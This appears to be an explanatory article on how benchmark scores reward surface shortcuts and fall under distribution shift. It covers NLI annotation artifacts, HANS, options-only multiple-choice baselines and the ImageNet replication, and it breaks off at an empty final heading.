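# Why benchmark scores reward surface pattern matching, and how small distribution shifts lower them

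## What a benchmark score measures and when it stops predicting

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset, a metric and a procedure that a research community shares to compare systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new method works. Governments have started to use them too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) cites the testing framework of the UK AI Safety Institute and Article 51 of the EU AI Act. All these groups use a score on one fixed set of questions to predict how a system will do on other questions. Researchers have tested this prediction many times by altering the questions or collecting new ones, and scores have often fallen. They still disagree about what causes the falls and how much they matter.

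GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to word problems) and a metric (exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer). Researchers score a system on a test set, a collection of examples they mean to keep out of its training. The metric turns the system's answers into a number, most often accuracy, the share of correct answers.

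### Test error and population error

A model's test error on a test set S of n examples, written L(S), is the number of wrong answers divided by n, and its accuracy is one minus the test error. The n examples are of little interest in themselves, since their answers are already known. People want to know the population error, L(D), which is the expected error on a fresh example from the distribution D. A distribution is the source of examples, described by how likely each kind of example is. Nobody can list every example that D might produce, so people use the test error to estimate the population error.

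L(S) is close to L(D) when S contains enough examples, they are drawn independently from D, and the system's builders did not use them to make it. Researchers usually arrange this by randomly splitting one dataset into a training set and a test set. The score predicts performance in later use only if the later examples also come from D. If they don't, there is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the distributions that two sets of examples come from.

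### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is not what the task is about. For example, if nearly every cow in a photo collection stands on grass, a classifier can find the cows by finding the grass, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures made the same way, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three score well on any test set made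 like the training set, so the score alone does not show which rule the network learned. A convolutional network would not have taken this particular shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use.

Some arithmetic makes the problem exact. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a cue agrees with the right answer in a share c of the items. A system follows the cue on a share w of the items and solves the rest with accuracy a. Its score is

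w·c + (1 − w)·a

With w = 0.5, a = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the score is 0.45 + 0.40, or 85%. On a second test set where the cue is no better than a coin toss (c = 0.5), the same system scores 0.25 + 0.40, or 65%.

A system that ignores the cue (w = 0) and solves 85% of the items scores 85% on both sets, so its score on the first set is the same as that of the system that relies on the cue. The cue-reliant system's score falls on the second set by w times the change in c, here 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 points. This fall does not depend on the accuracy a. A system with a = 1 and the same w would also fall by 20 points, from 95% to 75%. The fall therefore measures how much a system relies on the cue, provided that the new items are as hard as the old ones, a condition that causes a good deal of trouble in practice.

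Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), is a real dataset with the same structure. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached 60% accuracy on birds whose background didn't match. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) compared ordinary training with several methods designed to protect such minority groups. Ordinary training had the highest average accuracy, so choosing by average would have selected it, even though it had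 the lowest accuracy on its worst group.

A partial-input baseline can detect a shortcut without requiring new questions. The system gets only part of each question, so a high score reveals a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues mention a model that answered questions about a film without receiving the film. In the example above, a system that sees only the cue would score 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. This score measures c, a property of the dataset, but not w, which is how much a system given the full question relies on the shortcut. Estimating w requires items on which the cue fails.

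### Why training does not weed shortcuts out

Training usually means adjusting a system until its average error on the training examples, or in practice a smooth substitute for that error, is low. This average depends on how many answers are wrong, not on how the system reached the right ones, so the training objective does not favor a real solution over a cue that fits the training examples equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that, by definition, an objective computed on examples from one distribution does not determine performance on other distributions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, the same training procedure could produce many systems with equally strong held-out scores that behaved very differently in deployment.

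A model tends to learn whichever rule the learning algorithm finds more easily, and that is often the surface cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. The training data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, any of which was enough to classify every example. Performance was measured by AUC, which is 1.0 for perfect separation of two classes and 0.5 for guessing. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the AUC at 1.0, while scrambling only the simple feature lowered it to 0.5.

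A network can rely too heavily on a cue that predicts the label slightly worse than the solution does, if the cue is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this by varying two properties separately: predictivity, or how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image held a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too heavily on it, even where the square's colour was a slightly better predictor and the training objective therefore favoured the square. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

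More data can help, up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as something that looks for the shortest description of its training data. A rule then costs K + N·D bits, where K is the length of the rule itself, N the number of training examples and D the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A cue has a small K and a larger D; a solution has a large K and a smaller D. Setting the two costs equal gives the amount of data at which the solution becomes the cheaper choice:

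N = (K of the solution − K of the cue) / (D of the cue − D of the solution)

The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits with added misleading colours and watermarks. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though real networks shifted gradually and used both features near the switch. According to the formula, extra data stops helping when the cue works almost perfectly in the training data, because the denominator is then close to zero and the learner needs an enormous amount of the same kind of data before it switches. The switch can also be for the worse. In a second set-up, networks given enough examples switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the label better in training.

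### When an old and a new test set disagree

Besides shortcuts, contamination and adaptive overfitting can keep a benchmark score from predicting performance on other data. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions, answers or close paraphrases, which lets the system score by recall. Adaptive overfitting can occur without such a leak. If people try hundreds of variants of a system and keep the ones that score best on one test set, some of the gains will hold only on that test set.

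Suppose that researchers build a new test set S′, from a distribution D′ that they hope is close to D. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who collected the photographs of the ImageNet benchmark a second time, split the difference between the old error and the new one into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

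- The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the amount by which the old test error understates the population error because people fitted their systems to S.
- The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is the systematic change in error that comes from sampling the new examples differently.
- The sampling error, L(D′) − L(S′), is the luck of the draw in the new test set.

The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel, but it is hard to apply because only L(S) and L(S′) can be observed. Contamination counts toward the adaptivity gap, since training on the test set is the extreme form of fitting a system to it. The distribution gap includes losses from shortcuts that stop working when the data distribution changes.

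Sampling error is the easiest part to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is then

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy of 85% on 1,000 questions is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 83% to 87%. A 20-point fall between two sets of that size is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. With only 30 questions in each set, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 21 points either way, so the same fall could be due to chance.

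The formula tends to understate the uncertainty in scores on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, however few questions the system answered. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

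The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks generate several questions from one source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates with different names and numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

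### Four explanations for a lower score

Even an exact measure of population error doesn't show whether a benchmark has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour. The rats were actually smelling the paint, so the claim about their colour vision was wrong even though their performance in the maze was real. Bean and colleagues draw a similar distinction for GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of answering grade-school maths questions but a less clear measure of "logical reasoning".

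A lower score on new questions can have different implications for construct validity, depending on its cause. In the worked example, the score fell from 85% to 65% because the system relied on a shortcut that failed on the new questions, so the old score overstated what the system could do.

Removing contamination can produce the same two scores. A system that can solve 65% of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to four in every seven will score 85% on the old set and 65% on fresh questions. The old score was again too high, but the remedy is to use unseen questions, which may contain the same cues as before.

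The new questions may also be harder. A system that uses no shortcuts and has seen no leaked answers could then solve 85% of the old set and 65% of the new one, and both scores would be correct. Testing people on both sets is one way to check for this, although questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a machine.

Finally, the grading may be faulty. If the new answer key or marking program rejects a little under a quarter of correct answers, a system that still solves 85% of the questions will score 65%, which understates its performance. Someone has to read the rejected answers to find out whether this has happened.

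The three-part equation does not separate all of these causes, because failed shortcuts, harder questions and new grading faults all count toward the distribution gap. Two or more causes can also affect the same test. The cases that follow involve different causes.

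## Language inference tests that could be solved from word cues

In natural language inference, a system is given a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. Many researchers treated this task as a test of general language understanding. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) cite the view that solving it perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

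The largest datasets in their survey were SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), with about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with more than 400,000. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr photographs, and MultiNLI's come from several genres, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one was that she sells the sticks to support her family, and the contradiction was that she is not accepting money for them.

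The workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, so any habit they had when writing for a particular label became a clue to that label.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

Whether a hypothesis such as "a boy is asleep" follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a classifier that is given only the hypothesis should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres that were also in the training data and 52.3% on new genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues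 independently ran the same test with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

Certain words in the hypotheses predicted the labels. Entailed hypotheses often contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", because an easy way to write a true sentence is to replace "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something broader. For neutral hypotheses, workers added details that the premise didn't settle, such as "tall", "sad" or a clause with "because". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or described the person in the photograph as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

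Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the instructions. In the example given to SNLI's workers, the premise described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". The neutral hypothesis added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and workers also put purpose clauses in many of their own neutral hypotheses. Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses had a median of 9 words and punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

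Sentences generated by a program can also contain such clues. Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. In one of them, a program had made the non-entailed sentences by swapping single words, which often broke the grammar, so bad grammar predicted the label. In another, many hypotheses stated that someone or something was sentient, and the classifier correctly guessed that "experts" are sentient and a "campaign" is not. Poliak and colleagues treat this case separately because it involves knowledge about the world, not a quirk of the dataset.

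Gururangan and colleagues also estimated how much systems given both sentences rely on these cues. They split each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard items, which it had not. DIIN, the best of three strong models they tested, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI items from familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

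The scores also fit a milder reading, in which DIIN relies on word cues only part of the time. A system that only followed fastText's cues would score zero on the hard items. Suppose DIIN's accuracy is w·c + (1 − w)·a, where w is its reliance on the cue, c is the cue's accuracy, and a is DIIN's accuracy without the cue. Since c is 1 on the easy items and 0 on the hard ones, the gap between the two scores equals w if a is the same for both. That gives a w of about 0.21 for SNLI and 0.24 for MultiNLI. These estimates are rough. They would be too high if the hard items are harder for other reasons, and too low if DIIN uses cues that fastText can't pick up.

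### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is also a cue, but a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect it. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. According to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for pairs in MultiNLI's training data in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so always answering "entailment" would be right 89% of the time on these pairs.

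McCoy and colleagues then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, each of which gives the right answer on half of the items that test it. The main system they tested was BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text. They trained it further on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%.

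| Heuristic: the premise implies ... | A pair where this is wrong | BERT where the heuristic holds | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

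HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time. It got 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Three older models did about as badly or worse on HANS overall.

Harder sentences could also have lowered the scores, so McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, so HANS is harder for people too. But their accuracy was almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were on non-entailed pairs. Linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%.

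McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object, so it probably had the information it needed. MultiNLI contained too few examples in which the distinction changed the correct answer.

To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100%, after rounding, in all six categories of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). BERT could have memorised the templates instead of learning the general rule, so they repeated the training several times, each time leaving out six of the thirty sentence types and testing BERT on those six.

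The added examples had mixed effects. BERT's accuracy rose from 18% to 84% on one withheld type of non-entailed pair with a relative clause. But it fell from 100% to 0% on pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence does imply the second. The only passive sentences left in the added data were in non-entailed pairs, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. On a separate set of sentences with comparatives, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

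Researchers still use HANS to test ways of removing shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that after ordinary training on MultiNLI, the base version of BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads. A method that automatically searches for shortcuts and trains against them raised the score on those HANS pairs to 54.3%, while the MultiNLI score fell by about a point. The 54.3% is an average of three training runs, with a reported spread of 19 points either way.

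### An argument test with balanced cues

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, removed the main cues from a test by changing its design. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system chooses between two warrants, unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

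BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao found this surprising, because the items require background knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as what a monopoly is. They trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. The strongest cue was "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and the warrant that contained it was correct in 61% of those. In the test portion, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so BERT's score there must have come largely from other cues. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

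A revised version of the test balances the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated. When "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant becomes the correct one. Each pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so a system that uses only the warrants must score exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53%.

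This result is much stronger evidence than the 71% from warrants alone, because here BERT had the whole argument. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The conclusion holds for BERT as trained on this dataset, which had only 1,210 training examples. In 5 of the 20 original runs, BERT failed to learn even the training data properly.

### Whether models with the full input use the cues

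The argument test is an extreme case. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue against dismissing a model because its training data contains cues. They compare the model to a person trained on examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if shown only half of each example, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown all of it.

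Researchers tested RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, which scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They took 300 SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise in which she walks the ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would still label the pair a contradiction.

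RoBERTa's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Its average over all 300 items is about 73%, which is 18 points below its ordinary score but far above the 16% of a model that used only word counts. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but not proof. They accept the HANS results. The two findings are compatible, since RoBERTa could use the premise and still give wrong answers because of word overlap.

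*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models given the full input still relied on cues from only part of it, depending on the task and dataset. Researchers now run such tests outside language inference too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a test of AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. The researchers move one cue in the record, leave the error in place and check whether the judge's answer changes.

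A low partial-input score can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a dataset can contain trivial patterns that are visible only in the full input. Word overlap is one such pattern.

### Multiple-choice options without the question

Language models now do some of the writing that crowd workers used to do, and they leave similar word cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports on hypotheses that GPT-4 and other language models wrote. Two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the crowd workers' sentences labelled GPT-4's sentences with 82% and 88% accuracy. Similar classifiers had reached only 67% to 70% on SNLI itself, so GPT-4 seems to have used the workers' shortcuts more consistently than the workers did.

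Many current benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and the natural partial-input baseline for these is to show a model only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after training |
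|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

For MMMU-Pro, the model got neither the question nor the image. Other researchers have removed the images from medical questions. Comparing the first two rows suggests a cause. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, raising the number of options from four to ten. This should have made guessing harder, but machine-written wrong answers seem to differ from real answers in ways that a classifier can learn.

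Cleaning a dataset afterwards may not help. Other researchers had selected GoldenSwag, a subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, to reduce such problems, but the trained model scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%).

These scores come from a model trained specifically on the options. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that is also given the question doesn't necessarily use the shortcut.

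Larger models can do well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options, even without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (grade-school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning step by step before answering usually helped when the models had the question, but without it, reasoning raised accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

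The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they chose answers without seeing the question. Some of it was plainly superficial. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" from a list with a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. This was the right answer, because the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

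More often, though, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled some out or tried to infer the question. Among the ARC answers where a model guessed at the question, the guess matched the real question in meaning for 83% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. Inferring a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so the researchers argue that options-only success isn't always a sign of a flaw in the benchmark or the model. This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. The researchers call it "soft evidence", and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

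Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into an automatic check. They count an item as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of items. Of the twelve benchmarks they checked, the worst case they highlight had shortcuts in 21% of its items, far fewer than a raw options-only score might suggest. They also found that the machine-written wrong answers in MMLU-Pro had lowered models' scores partly because some items now had more than one correct answer.

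Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the options and use answer matching, in which a model answers the question in its own words and a second model checks whether the response means the same as the reference answer. They compared this with multiple choice on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check exactly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the exact check and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, answer matching with a small model scored 0.97 and multiple choice scored 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice errors came from questions that the model could answer correctly only when it was given the options.

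## ImageNet collected a second time

Recht and colleagues repeated the procedures behind two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran existing classifiers on the new test images. They tried to make these images as similar as possible to the old ones, whereas the questions in HANS and the balanced argument test were changed on purpose. If the old scores had been good estimates, the new ones should have matched them to within a point or so, but every model scored lower.

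### Repeating the collection

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. The images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its noun, because the mix of nouns within a class affects how hard the class is to classify. The most common noun in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". They then looked for unused images under the 25 most common nouns in each class and kept the nouns in their original proportions. In the original project, students had picked the images and researchers had checked them, so one member of the new team took the students' role and another the researchers'. They collected 2,000 new images and ran no classifier on them until the collection was complete.

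ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For the new version, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, and used only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. The instructions and layout closely followed the originals. The new test set has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

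### Lower scores in almost the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With test sets of this size, chance would account for only a point or two.

| Model | Benchmark | Old images | New images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
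| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (the best) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Researchers also report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of the ImageNet competition scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues equate the drop with about five years of progress.

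The order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third, and most others moved by a place or two or not at all. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

For ResNet-152, this gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. The line for CIFAR-10 is steeper, with a slope of 1.69.

### What the slope says about overfitting

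Researchers had been tuning models on these two test sets for almost a decade, so adaptive overfitting was an obvious possible explanation. Later models went through more rounds of selection on the same images. If that selection had inflated scores, it should have inflated the later models' scores most, and those models should have lost the most accuracy on new images.

Suppose an early model scores 70% on the old images and a later one scores 80%, but half of this ten-point gain comes from fitting the test set. On new images that are just as hard, the models would score 70% and 75%, so each point gained on the old set would add only half a point on the new one, a slope of 0.5. The measured slopes were above 1 on both benchmarks, which means the later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the distribution gap, the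 systematic difference between the old and new images.

The slope can't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. If tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the line would have moved down without changing its slope. To check, researchers would need images that ImageNet's makers set aside at the start and kept hidden, and the team knew of none.

The team also tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

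- About 8% of the old test images were near-copies of training images. Without them, a model that scored 93% would still have scored about 92.4%.
- Adjusting a model's training settings again raised its accuracy on the new images by half a point at most.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data barely helped with the other half. Accuracy went from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.
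- A network trained to tell the old test images from the new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Nine graduate students also labelled the images that were hardest for the models, about 5% of each set. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones. Only 115 of these images came from the new set, so the team calls this a preliminary study, but it suggests that whatever made the new images harder for models did not make them harder for people.

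### How strictly the images were chosen

For ImageNet, the team found that the images' selection frequency had a large effect on accuracy. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it when they are asked for its class. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also contained some of the old ImageNet images, whose selection frequency averaged 0.71.

Recht and colleagues then built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. For MatchedFrequency, they matched the distribution of selection frequencies they had measured in each class's original images. For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. For TopImages, they took the ten most often selected images in each class.

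| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old images |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, so labelling errors are an unlikely cause of the differences. The ImageNet drops described above come from MatchedFrequency, the closest copy of the original. Moving from TopImages to MatchedFrequency lowers accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends as much on how selectively the test images were chosen as on which of these networks is tested.

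### A model in which images differ only in difficulty

Recht and colleagues also worked out how a change in difficulty could produce the straight lines. In their model, each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below x. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as skill rises further above difficulty.

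Suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal draw Z is below s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is below s. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, so Z + τ has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy α on the whole test set is then

α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

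The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts accuracies to the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill:

Φ⁻¹(α) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

Now take an old test set with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² and a new one with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². A classifier has the same skill on both. Solving the equation for s on the old set and putting the result into the equation for the new set gives

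Φ⁻¹(α_new) = u · Φ⁻¹(α_orig) + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Neither u nor v depends on s, so all classifiers lie on the same line. If the new images are harder on average, v is negative. Every score then moves down the same line, and the order of the classifiers stays the same.

The numbers in the table above allow a rough check. In the simplest case, the difficulties are equally spread out in both sets, so u is 1 and every model drops by the same amount on the probit scale. ResNet-152's scores of 78.3% and 67.0% become 0.78 and 0.44 on that scale, a drop of 0.34. The same drop predicts 23% for Fisher vectors, 43% for AlexNet and 73% for PNASNet. The measured values were 24.1%, 44.0% and 72.2%. The straight line in plain percentages does worse at the bottom of the range, where it predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors. Recht and colleagues also got better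 fits on the probit scale.

In this calculation, AlexNet loses more percentage points than PNASNet even though the images became harder by the same amount for both. A slope above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the better models are less sensitive to the change. Recht and colleagues offer this model of image difficulty only as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation. Other formulas for difficulty would also produce a line.

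### Noise in the workers' votes

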